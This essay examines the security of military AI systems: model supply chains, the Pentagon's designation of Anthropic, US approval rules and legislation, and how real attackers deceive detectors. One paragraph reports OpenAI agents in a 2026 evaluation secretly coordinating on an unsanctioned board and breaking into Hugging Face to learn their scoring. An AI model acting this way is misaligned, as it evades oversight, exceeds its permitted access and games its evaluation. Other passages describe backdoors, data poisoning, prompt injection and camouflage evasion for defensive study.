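An engineer who needs a model that is available only as a pickle file can open it on an isolated machine with no network connection and no passwords or secret data. She can then save the weights in a safe format, move only that file out and wipe the machine. These steps take little effort and remove nearly all the risk from code hidden in the file. They can't remove a backdoor learned in training, because the backdoor is in the weights, and converting the file doesn't change them.

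### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components with their versions, suppliers and dependencies, often with a hash for each. It is most useful after someone discovers a flaw. When a serious flaw in the logging library Log4j became public in December 2021, many organisations spent weeks working out which of their systems contained it. With complete SBOMs, they could have searched for Log4j by name.

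The AI equivalent of a software bill of materials (SBOM) also lists the base model, training datasets, training method, test results and known limitations. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main SBOM formats, now have fields for these.

But the owner can't tell from a list of parts how a model behaves. Two models trained separately on the same data with the same code have the same list, though one might miss a vehicle that the other finds. A hosted model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent over three months, and users had no earlier version to go back to.

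They propose something closer to the lockfile that programmers use to fix exact package versions. It would record the combination of model, adapter, prompt, filters and search index that passed testing together, and software could refuse to start any other. An army can do this for models it stores itself, but when it uses a model through a supplier's interface, only the supplier knows which weights produced an answer.

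### A compromised library and a breached host

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program send requests to many companies' language models in the same way. Early in 2026, attackers compromised a component of its build system and published a release that stole cloud logins and the keys to users' servers. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that signatures give no protection against this attack, because the project's own build system produced the release and could give the malicious code a valid signature.

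A classified enclave would probably have kept the stolen keys from leaving, but it would not have stopped a release designed to delete or alter files. A buyer can also wait a week or two before installing new releases, so that other users are likely to find a malicious one first. Waiting conflicts with the NCSC's advice to deal with flaws in exposed systems within hours. The sensible compromise is to delay releases that only add features and install urgent security fixes after a quick check.

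Attackers can also target the site that distributes the models, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how OpenAI was scoring the agents.

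An intruder who can change both a model file and the hash published next to it can deceive everyone who checks the file against that hash. A military buyer should therefore record its own hash of the copy it tested, keep that copy on its own servers and install from there.

### Code written with AI

AI now writes some of the software that surrounds a military model. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes the US rules for this, an instruction called "Accelerated Mission Software" that took effect on 8 September 2026. Developers must treat AI-generated code as "unverified input" and remain fully accountable for it. The code goes through the same kinds of review and security testing as human-written code, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a security-critical or safety-critical function.

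Development teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets used to generate or test software. According to MeriTalk, this record goes into the evidence for each program, "analogous to the SBOM". If a coding model turns out to tend to introduce a particular flaw, the Pentagon can look up which programs to recheck. The record covers the AI used to build the software, which isn't necessarily the AI that runs inside the weapon. For the AI in the weapon, the instruction requires a separate risk assessment and continuous performance monitoring.

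Other provisions guard against leaks. Developers may not enter non-public code or system designs into AI tools unless the tools run on the department's systems and have its approval. Suppliers of approved tools must guarantee by contract that they won't use government data or prompts to train public models, and must allow audits.

Human review is likely to be the weak point, since AI produces code much faster than people can read it carefully. Requiring a person's approval only for critical functions keeps the workload manageable, but somebody has to recognise which functions are critical. For example, the routine that converts a box in a drone's video into map coordinates may look like ordinary arithmetic, but a mistake in it could send a strike to the wrong road.

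### What the supplier still controls

A supplier that hosts a model for its customers can change it, watch how they use it or stop the service. If the supplier instead delivers the weights and the buyer runs them on a closed network, the model stays as it is until someone replaces it. The buyer still depends on the supplier for repairs and new versions.

Poland's purchase of the Maven Smart System has given it some of this independence. Banner and Backbone's newsletter *This Week in Palantalk* reports that Poland signed a five-year deal worth about $300 million on 27 November 2026. According to the defence minister, the Polish military will keep the servers, the data and "all the keys". Holding the servers should make it much harder for Palantir to read the data or switch the system off from outside. But Palantir will presumably still write the updates, and Poland has not explained what its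 targeting staff would do if the contract ended.

Suppliers' decisions have already affected wartime operations. In 2022 Elon Musk declined a Ukrainian request to extend his company's Starlink satellite service to Sevastopol in Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. A supplier's government can also interrupt supply. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, write that the US Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on two Anthropic models on 12 June 2026 and lifted them on 30 June. A foreign force that relied on either model could have lost access for 18 days even if Anthropic had wanted to keep serving it. China has similar worries about American hardware. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that the company's H20 chips could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that the chips had any such function.

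In the United States, the presidential memorandum NSPM-11 of June 2026 requires that no company be able to disable or alter a system. Engineers can meet much of this requirement with conventional controls. They can keep the weights on government servers, close the supplier's remote accounts and remove any licence check that contacts the company. The machines can also reject any update that lacks a government signature, even if the supplier has signed it. An army may still want to be able to disable a drone that the enemy has captured, in which case the army, not the manufacturer, should hold the key that authorises the command.

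### The designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon took its concern about supplier control much further with Anthropic, whose Claude models US defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

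On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth signed formal decisions under two separate laws on 3 March. One rested mainly on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with the company. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could contain hidden backdoors. He also cited the company's contract demands, its "increasingly hostile" dealings with the press and an executive's questions about the use of Claude in an operation.

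The government could not support its claim that Anthropic might interfere during an operation. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and cannot see users' prompts. Changing the model means installing a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test first. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might supply a poisoned replacement. Any company that supplies trained models could do this, and tests can miss a backdoor. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

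Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law at issue, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She found no reason to expect covert sabotage from a company that had argued openly about its contract. She also found that Hegseth had not seriously considered milder measures, and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

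In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the other designation on 25 September under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. That law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that manipulation does not require a bad motive and that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation. The judges noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes their concern that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage".

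Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive or subversive, like the other acts on the list, and that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor whose terms it disliked. National Law Review similarly concludes that a company selling everyday products might qualify as a risk if it can update its software or cut off a customer for not paying.

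Both rulings stand because they concern different laws. As a result, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one will probably succeed, because the court has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

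### Security risks and contract disputes

The best general argument for the Pentagon's position comes from the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier's power to withhold, alter or set conditions on a technology can create an operational risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage. This is true, because a unit whose software stops working has the same problem whatever the supplier's motive. But the argument applies to most software companies, so excluding one does little about the risk from the others. Local copies, independent tests and government control of updates reduce the risk from all of them.

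A supplier's terms of use are a matter of contract. Judge Lin's ruling describes the limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude as purely contractual, with no technical means of enforcement. The appeal judges worried that Anthropic could enforce those limits through training. The two views may be compatible, because a deployed model can't acquire new refusals but its replacement might have them. A buyer that rejects a supplier's terms can choose another supplier, and Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to do so.

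Refusals already in a model are a technical matter, since a system that declines a lawful task is not working as its operator needs. Testers can measure how often this happens. If a model refuses none of 3,000 realistic tasks, they can be 95 percent confident that its true refusal rate is below 0.1 percent (1 − 0.05^(1/3000)). The Pentagon would need to run this test on any company's model, because other developers also train theirs to refuse some requests.

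MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials told the court the designation could also discourage developers from adding safeguards to their models. That is hard to verify, but a company that wants defence contracts now has a reason to avoid any restriction the Pentagon might dislike.

A supplier in a rival state is closer to what Judge Henderson thought Congress had in mind. *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence* (Howard and Lerman, 2026) treats federal restrictions on the Chinese company DeepSeek as a sign that the government is relying more on its supply-chain powers. DeepSeek can't switch off a model that somebody has downloaded and runs offline, so the technical worry there is what the weights contain.

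Even a justified change of supplier is slow. The Pentagon gave its organisations 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Developers adjust prompts, filters and test thresholds to the behaviour of one model, so they have to retest the whole system when they replace it. A command that can't do without its language model should have a second one tested and ready before it needs to switch.

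## How approval rules and law join the two kinds of safeguard

The system around a model must be retested every time the model changes, and commanders want new models quickly. The US Defense Department therefore authorizes the computers and assesses each model separately, then keeps the evidence on both in one file. The department's AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide, whose second version dates from July 2025, sets out these rules. It covers conventional cyber defence in detail but is much vaguer about how developers should show that a model resists deception.

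### A detector on its way to approval

Suppose an Army laboratory has trained a new vehicle detector and wants to run it on a ground station that receives drone video. The station's owner first rates how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do. The ratings determine which security measures, known as controls, the owner must select from a government catalogue.

The owner then seeks an authorization to operate for the infrastructure layer. Assessors check the controls and scan the servers for known flaws. The guide likens this layer to a "security wrapper", because it monitors the model and responds to incidents as well as supplying computing power. An authorizing official weighs the remaining risk and decides whether the system may run. Gabriele Chiulli held this role for the Army's NGC2 prototype.

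The detector goes through a shorter procedure called Assess Only rather than getting its own authorization. Data scientists and security staff collect evidence on the model's origin, its training, the results of scans and security tests, and any changes since, along with a software bill of materials. They add this evidence to the ground station's file. An assessor reviews the whole file, and the official makes one decision about the detector and ground station together. If serious problems remain, the official can refuse approval or grant it with conditions and a plan to fix the problems.

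A detector on the drone goes through much the same process. The evidence goes into the drone's file if the drone has its own authorization, or into a larger system's file if the drone's computer went through Assess Only as a component of that system.

Security staff review the controls at least once a year. An improved detector needs new evidence but typically no new authorization, though the authorizing official can demand one if the risk has changed. When engineers harden the servers, data scientists have to retest the detector in case the change affected it. Officials may also accept the risk of leaving a system unmonitored if they record their reasons. They would probably have to accept that risk for a drone that flies without a communications link.

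This process works poorly for a model that keeps learning in service, because the evidence in the file describes an earlier version of the model. The guide lists continued training after deployment as a threat, but leaves each organisation to decide when the model should stop learning.

### The case for one process

A detector can't check logins or encrypt the disk it is stored on. If the ground station already does both, the laboratory can cite the station's controls instead of building its own, which is called inheritance. Without inheritance, a platform with 20 models, each replaced four times a year, would need 80 authorizations a year. The reduced paperwork also helps a unit quickly replace a model in which it has just discovered a backdoor.

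The process also subjects AI projects to the ordinary rules. The familiar controls address the weaknesses the Inspector General found in such projects in 2020. Security staff who have never trained a model can start with measures they already understand.

Under the guide, one official sees the evidence on both the model and the computers. If AI were approved separately, there might be two signatures but no one responsible for the model and computers together. A second command can also reuse the evidence instead of repeating the work, provided it checks that the evidence suits its own mission. For example, a detector tested over desert may do poorly over Baltic forest.

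### Many threats, few model-specific measures

The guide lists 23 threats to AI systems in operation, including evasion, model extraction and denial of service. It covers all of them in one general paragraph that calls for configuration control, identification, encryption, contingency planning, scanning and monitoring. Identification is a good defence against an outsider who wants to query the model thousands of times, but it does not prevent physical evasion, such as hiding a launcher under a painted net.

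This comparison is a little unfair to the guide. The threats come from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, and some entries, such as "Verify Attack", are steps in an attack rather than separate dangers. A longer table lists about 120 controls for AI systems in operation and marks more than 100 of them for models. The DoD says the most significant change in the second version is the addition of controls for assessing models.

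Most of these controls still concern accounts, logs and settings. Input validation, output filtering and tainting are probably the closest to model-specific safeguards. Input validation, as NIST defines it, checks that an input has the expected format and content, such as length or range of values. A video frame of a disguised launcher would pass because its size and colour values are valid, and a captured document with a hidden instruction would pass because the instruction is ordinary text. Output filtering might catch a truck that appears to move at 400 kilometres an hour, but it can't catch an object the model failed to mark. Tainting plants marked data so that an owner can recognise stolen data, so it helps only after a theft.

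Neither adversarial training nor backdoor scanning appears in the table. Elsewhere, the guide tells developers to harden the model, use the department's AI scanning tools and test in realistic contested conditions. But it sets no pass mark and says there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" to how much evidence is enough, so two officials could demand very different tests of the same detector.

The guide also states that authorizing officials are not responsible for model performance, although performance figures should inform their decisions. This is reasonable for ordinary errors, since a network specialist is a poor judge of how well a detector recognises trucks. It works less well for attacks that show up only as poor performance. For example, the detector might find 95 percent of launchers in ordinary footage but only 60 percent of those under a new kind of netting. The data scientists would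 report the 95 percent, and the security staff would scan the software and find no known flaws, because catalogues of software vulnerabilities do not cover camouflage. Both groups would have done their jobs, but the official could approve the system without anyone having measured its performance against the netting.

For weapons, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, revised in 2023, partly fills this gap. It requires realistic tests of whether a weapon works against adaptive adversaries who take practicable countermeasures, which clearly include netting. But software that only puts boxes on a commander's map is probably not a weapon system under the directive, even if the commander uses the map to choose targets.

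The guide leaves out zero trust because zero trust protects data whether or not AI is involved. This omission avoids giving engineers two sets of instructions for the same network, but it leaves some questions about agents unanswered, such as whether an assistant should lose access to a unit's files once it has opened a captured document. A general zero-trust plan written for people and laptops may not cover this.

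How much the guide matters depends partly on who applies it. Every system needs an authorization, but the organisation largely chooses the controls for a model, and the guide is not retroactive. The guide has become more binding on developers of proprietary software. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, the September 2026 software instruction allows them to use only AI services built to the guide's cybersecurity requirements.

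### What Congress ordered

Two sections of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025, tell the Pentagon to go further. The first, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the defence secretary 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. It names seven threats that the policy must cover:

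- model files that run code when someone loads them (serialization attacks)
- tampering with models
- data leakage
- prompt injection
- model extraction
- jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its own rules
- supply-chain attacks

The list of seven threats suits commercial language models better than drone detectors. It omits evasion, which is among the 23 threats in the Pentagon's guide. The policy could still cover evasion, since the seven are only examples. The section also calls for standards that protect systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation", but an enemy crew that hides its launcher under a net has not manipulated a Pentagon system. Officials who read the law narrowly could therefore comply without testing whether disguises fool their detectors.

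Section 1512 also goes beyond security software by requiring workforce training and standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. It ordered a review of the department's practices, with a report due to the two armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The report must identify gaps in protection against AI-specific threats and assess the risks of authorized and unauthorized AI software, including models from foreign countries of concern. An honest account of those gaps would be valuable because the published test record contains so little about models.

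The second, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), concerns AI that the Pentagon acquires. It requires a security framework for source code, weights, training data and development methods, followed by contract rules that make suppliers comply with it. The risks it lists include insiders, counterfeit parts, data poisoning, tampering and theft. The rules would bind companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon. *CMMC For AI?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, suggests that the Pentagon buys enough to make such rules a de facto standard well beyond defence.

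Protection has to be proportional to the risk that would follow if someone stole or tampered with the technology. The most capable AI systems take priority, and the strictest requirements must offer protection similar to that given to national security systems, which is close to the aim of the SL5 standard. Prioritising by capability makes good sense for large language models. A drone's detector is less capable, but it comes within the enemy's reach on every flight, so a framework that judged systems only by their general ability would protect it too little.

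Congress also told the Pentagon to make the extra requirements for defending against the most capable attackers apply to all its software where feasible, but allowed some parts to be specific to highly capable AI. This is probably the right approach to theft, because most of the protection is conventional and a contractor is less likely to make mistakes when following one set of rules. But backdoor scanning and evasion tests have no equivalent in ordinary software, so the permission for AI-specific parts is very important. The law lets the Pentagon decide how much to use that permission. The Pentagon must also weigh the security gained against how much the requirements would slow AI development.

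Another part of the act may do more to join security and performance. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, due by June 2027, which must include standards for performance, testing procedures and security requirements. If one assessment covers all of these, the detector's score against netting would be harder to overlook.

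Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) reports that the act also required the Pentagon to harmonise its cybersecurity rules by June 2026, removing duplicate and inconsistent requirements, including those for contractors. The Pentagon therefore had to cut cybersecurity rules while writing new ones for AI. It can do both if the AI rules cover only what the general rules do not.

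Neither the Section 1512 policy nor the August report seems to be public as of early December 2026. Officials may still have met the deadlines, because the law requires them to send the report only to the committees, and the department can circulate a policy internally. But contractors can't prepare for requirements they haven't seen. Section 1513 required a progress update to Congress, also by 16 June, but set no deadline for the framework itself.

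### The halt to contractor certification

Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to build its framework onto existing programmes and names the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) as one of them. CMMC checks whether defence contractors protect sensitive but unclassified government information on their own networks. In its first phase, companies mostly assessed themselves. The second phase, due on 10 November 2026, would have required many of them to pass an assessment by an outside firm.

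On 13 July, the Pentagon suspended the second phase of its cybersecurity certification program and began a 60-day review (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*). Self-assessments continued. Contracting officers were told in a memo of 3 September to remove requirements for outside assessment (MeriTalk, *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*).

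Cost was the main complaint. The head of a five-person company told a congressional hearing in November that he had received a quote of just under $200,000 for an outside assessment, including preparation and fixing any problems. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and that over half supported the pause and some reform. The assessment firms, which have a commercial interest in the answer, reasonably asked how anyone would now prove that contractors follow the rules.

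Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said at the Billington CyberSecurity Summit in September that "compliance doesn't equal security" and that the department wants to move away from checks at a single point in time. Continuous checks would suit AI well. A supplier may replace a model several times between assessments, so last year's certificate is weak evidence about the current version. But the checks still have to measure the right thing, because a company that monitors its patches and logins around the clock could deliver a poisoned detector without noticing.

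The halt complicates Section 1513 because its drafters expected to extend a working certification programme. The Pentagon can still write the framework, and the law lets it use other programmes where CMMC doesn't fit. But if officials attached AI requirements to CMMC now, they would mostly have to take contractors' word for compliance. Waiting for the reform would spare companies from preparing twice, but it would leave AI suppliers under general rules for longer.

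CMMC was never well suited to model testing. The NIST standard that contractors still have to follow, SP 800-171, protects the confidentiality of government information. It therefore helps prevent theft of weights or labelled images, but it isn't designed to stop poisoning, which damages integrity. Davies similarly complained that CMMC didn't mention how to make a factory's production line resilient. An AI section would need new kinds of evidence, such as records of where training data came from, and assessors able to judge it.

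Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported on 27 October that the reform task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps. According to a witness at the November hearing, the task force found that clearer marking of sensitive information could do the most to reduce the number of companies facing these costs. Marking also matters for AI, because a contractor may not know whether a model fine-tuned on sensitive drone footage is itself sensitive. If nobody marks the weights, the company may store them on a less protected network than the one holding the footage.

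### Incident reporting waits for Congress

Approval works better if officials hear about attacks on similar systems elsewhere. Ordinary cyber reports may not cover a detector that misses vehicles with a white bar, because nobody broke into anything.

Early drafting of the fiscal 2027 act addressed this. A list of provisions from a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee includes a Defense Department programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. Neither is law. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, but that the Senate had failed to open debate on its own a week earlier and had not taken it up since. In mid-November, committee staff were negotiating a compromise. The reporting programme will take effect only if the final text includes it and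 Congress acts before 3 January 2027, when the bills expire and a Democratic majority starts the process again.

A separate Senate bill, proposed by the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand, would put duties on companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). They would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovery, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days of realising that the problem was serious. They would also have to disclose who has access to the weights and certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

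The reports on model behaviour would be the most useful part, since a supplier sees far more use of its models than any one customer does. The $100 million threshold spares small firms but excludes many makers of specialised detectors. A company can report quickly only what it has noticed, and it may not notice a backdoor.

### NIST, British and NATO rules

NIST is working on more specific guidance. In August 2025 it proposed five overlays, each of which selects and adapts controls from its general catalogue for one kind of AI. They cover generative AI assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. An owner could apply one set of measures to a vehicle detector and another to an assistant that can send messages. The Pentagon's controls draw on the same catalogue, so the department could adopt the overlays without building a new process.

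The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, announced in September 2025, is broader. It has five phases, from design to operations, and replaces periodic paperwork with automation and continuous monitoring. None of its ten published principles is specific to AI. Its main benefit for models is likely to be that officials would see changes soon after they happened. But a dashboard that tracks only patches and logins would show no problem even if a detector missed every launcher under netting. Data scientists would have to add measures of the model's behaviour, such as its score on a fixed set of difficult images.

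Britain gives more responsibility to the people who run each programme. In 2023 the Ministry of Defence began replacing formal security accreditation with an approach called Secure by Design, under which programme teams are responsible for security throughout a system's life. Its AI policy, JSP 936, issued in November 2024, requires the ministry's major organisations to appoint senior officers for responsible AI. These officers have a clear duty to ask how a model behaves, a question the American guide leaves outside the authorizing official's responsibilities. But a programme team under pressure to deliver may be too lenient about its own system.

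The British government's civilian code of practice on AI cybersecurity, published in January 2025, is voluntary but more precise about models. Developers who follow it document their data, models and prompts, and treat a major update as a new version that needs fresh security tests. The American process also requires evidence about a new model, but leaves more of what that evidence must cover to local judgement.

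NATO's rules are the most general of these. The alliance's 2021 AI strategy commits members to test the safety, security and robustness of AI within clearly defined uses and throughout its life. Defined uses matter because a detector reliable enough to direct an analyst's attention may be too easy to deceive for use in a weapon that chooses its own target. A 2024 revision called for shared testing facilities across the alliance, which could help smaller members that can't afford their own red teams. But each government still decides what its forces may use, and the strategy sets no minimum test score for models.

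## Which safeguards to put first

Approval rules leave a programme manager to decide whether to pay first for conventional cyber defence, such as hardening a server, or for model-specific safeguards, such as testing a detector against camouflage nets. There are good arguments for starting with either, and the right order depends mainly on how an enemy can reach the particular system. For the worst failures, limits on what the system may do when it is wrong probably matter more than either kind of safeguard.

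### What attackers do in practice

Attackers tend to choose the easiest method that works, and it seldom involves advanced mathematics. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident caused by the kind of input that researchers optimise using a model's gradient. They also studied data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the company's software could not confidently classify some 9,000 samples, so human experts had to sort them. Most were unlike anything in the training data. The team found decades-old tricks in a small subset of the rest.

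The team also examined a 2021 contest in which participants had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but were the last to submit. The third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal in a hurry would probably prefer the third-placed team's approach, but academic papers rarely measure the time an attacker spends. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending models that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, only three gave a cost in money.

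Later work mostly supports this. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's red team, reports that basic techniques often work as well as gradient methods and sometimes better. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on software that monitors networks for intruders, still cites no case of a real attacker using gradients to evade such software.

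*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) points out that once an attacker has broken into the computers, ordinary cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical ones. The intruder can slow the detector, quietly reduce its accuracy or flood analysts with false detections. For example, the intruder can alter the routine that rescales pixel values before the detector receives them, which distorts every frame.

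Conventional controls also block more attacks for the effort. Least privilege on a training server makes it harder to steal weights, edit labels or sabotage the detector, and engineers know how to install and audit it. Adversarial training protects against a narrower set of attacks and reduces accuracy on ordinary images. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue and suggests how changes to the surrounding system could have reduced the risk. Some of the attacks would not have achieved what a real attacker wants, and others were carried out by academics without malice.

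This evidence comes mostly from civilian systems that have several layers of protection. Facebook's spam defence, for example, mixes machine learning with other techniques. Its first layers block attacks that depend on large numbers of queries, and few events reach the deep-learning model in the last layer. A drone's detector may have no earlier layers to filter what the enemy puts in front of its camera.

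The phishing data also supports some model-specific work. The people who made the phishing pages confused a model without breaking into anything, even if they never calculated a gradient. This gives an army reason to test detectors against nets, dummies and mud first, and then against optimised patterns. When Apruzzese and colleagues ask in their slides whether real attackers compute gradients, they answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

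### Why work on the model can't wait

Even a perfectly secured network will carry video of a disguised launcher, or a captured document with a hidden instruction, to the model. Attackers are already planting such instructions on the public web. A 2026 Google study, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, found that malicious cases rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. A relative rise doesn't show how common they are, but Google expects them to grow in number and sophistication.

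Defences for models also take years to develop. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (Hoffman, 2021) describes a February 2020 study that defeated 13 published defences against deceptive inputs. Five years later, Nasr and colleagues defeated most of 12 newer defences for language models. A programme that secures its whole network before starting on the model may field the model with little protection against deception. Some of the work also can't be done late. If developers keep no records when they collect a million training images, nobody can later reconstruct where the images came from.

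The lack of known attacks on military models is weak evidence that they are safe. A stolen password usually leaves a trace in a log, but when a detector misses a launcher, the only record is ordinary video with no box drawn around the launcher. If an enemy had deceived detectors 20 times, with a 2 percent chance each time that somebody would recognise and report the attack, there would still be a 67 percent chance (0.98²⁰) of no reports. According to DARPA, no well-developed capability exists to assess fielded AI systems for such weaknesses, which leaves few people able to find them.

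### What Chinese military writers say about attacking AI

Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025), by Singer and Graham, describes a night exercise at the Zhurihe training ground in the Gobi Desert. The Red commander scattered dummy guns and devices that imitated the signatures of troops and units across the range. The Blue side's sensors and AI-assisted targeting misidentified them as real artillery. Blue fired on them, which revealed its own positions, and had lost more than half its fire units by the time the controllers stopped the exercise.

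In May 2025 *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), divided attacks on enemy AI into three groups and recommended using all three at once. Attacks on data include corrupting training examples and using coatings and emitters to make one vehicle look like another to cameras, radar and heat sensors. Attacks on algorithms use inputs designed to exploit a model's weaknesses. Attacks on computing power include missile and cyber strikes on data centres, and large amounts of electromagnetic noise that tie up scarce processors.

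Network defenders could stop some of the poisoning and hacking, but not the coatings, dummies or noise. Chinese companies already sell inflatable dummy radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts, and camouflage that works against radar, infrared and visible light at once. Such camouflage weakens the case for relying on a second sensor, because it may deceive a thermal sensor as well as a camera.

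Chinese authors worry about the same attacks on their own systems. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 100 articles from journals and newspapers linked to the PLA. They found concern about backdoors, malicious code, fake signals and maps, and attacks on computing centres and power plants. Wang and colleagues caution that academic articles may not reflect what Chinese units do. The articles are therefore better evidence of intent than of ability. Outside China, the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) proposes that the United States secretly corrupt the training data of its adversaries' military AI.

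### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose an enemy can compromise a system through its network, its inputs or its suppliers, with yearly probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. If these are independent, the chance of at least one compromise in a year is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃).

The numbers in this table are invented, because nobody has published measurements of these probabilities for a military system. The command server is a connected system with many users. The drone seeker is the camera, computer and detector that guide a drone to its target without a data link.

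| | Command server | Drone seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Network risk | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Input risk | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Supplier risk | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Total risk** | **0.316** | **0.348** |
| Total after halving network risk | 0.231 | 0.342 |
| Total after halving input risk | 0.278 | 0.209 |
| Total after halving supplier risk | 0.298 | 0.331 |

Halving the network risk helps the server most. For the seeker it makes almost no difference, while halving the input risk cuts the total by two-fifths. The general rule is that halving pᵢ lowers P by

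(1 − P) × pᵢ / (2(1 − pᵢ)).

This expression grows with pᵢ, so if every halving costs the same, the owner should start with the most likely route.

The seeker's owner may not be able to halve the input risk, because many model defences have performed poorly. But lowering it only slightly, from 0.30 to 0.293, reduces the total risk as much as halving the network risk. An owner can therefore gain more from a mediocre safeguard on the most likely attack route than from an excellent one elsewhere.

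Cost can change which safeguard should come first. If halving the server's network risk costs $4 million and halving its input risk costs $1 million, spending on the input risk gives a larger risk reduction per million dollars (0.038 against 0.021), even though the network risk is greater.

### Where the calculation fails

The risks are not independent, because an attacker with access to the network can attack the model more easily. Suppose the server's input risk is 0.18 in a year when someone breaks in and steals the weights, and 0.08 otherwise. With a 0.20 chance of such a break-in, the average is 0.10, as in the table (0.2 × 0.18 + 0.8 × 0.08). Halving the chance of a break-in would also lower the input risk to 0.09, without any change to the model.

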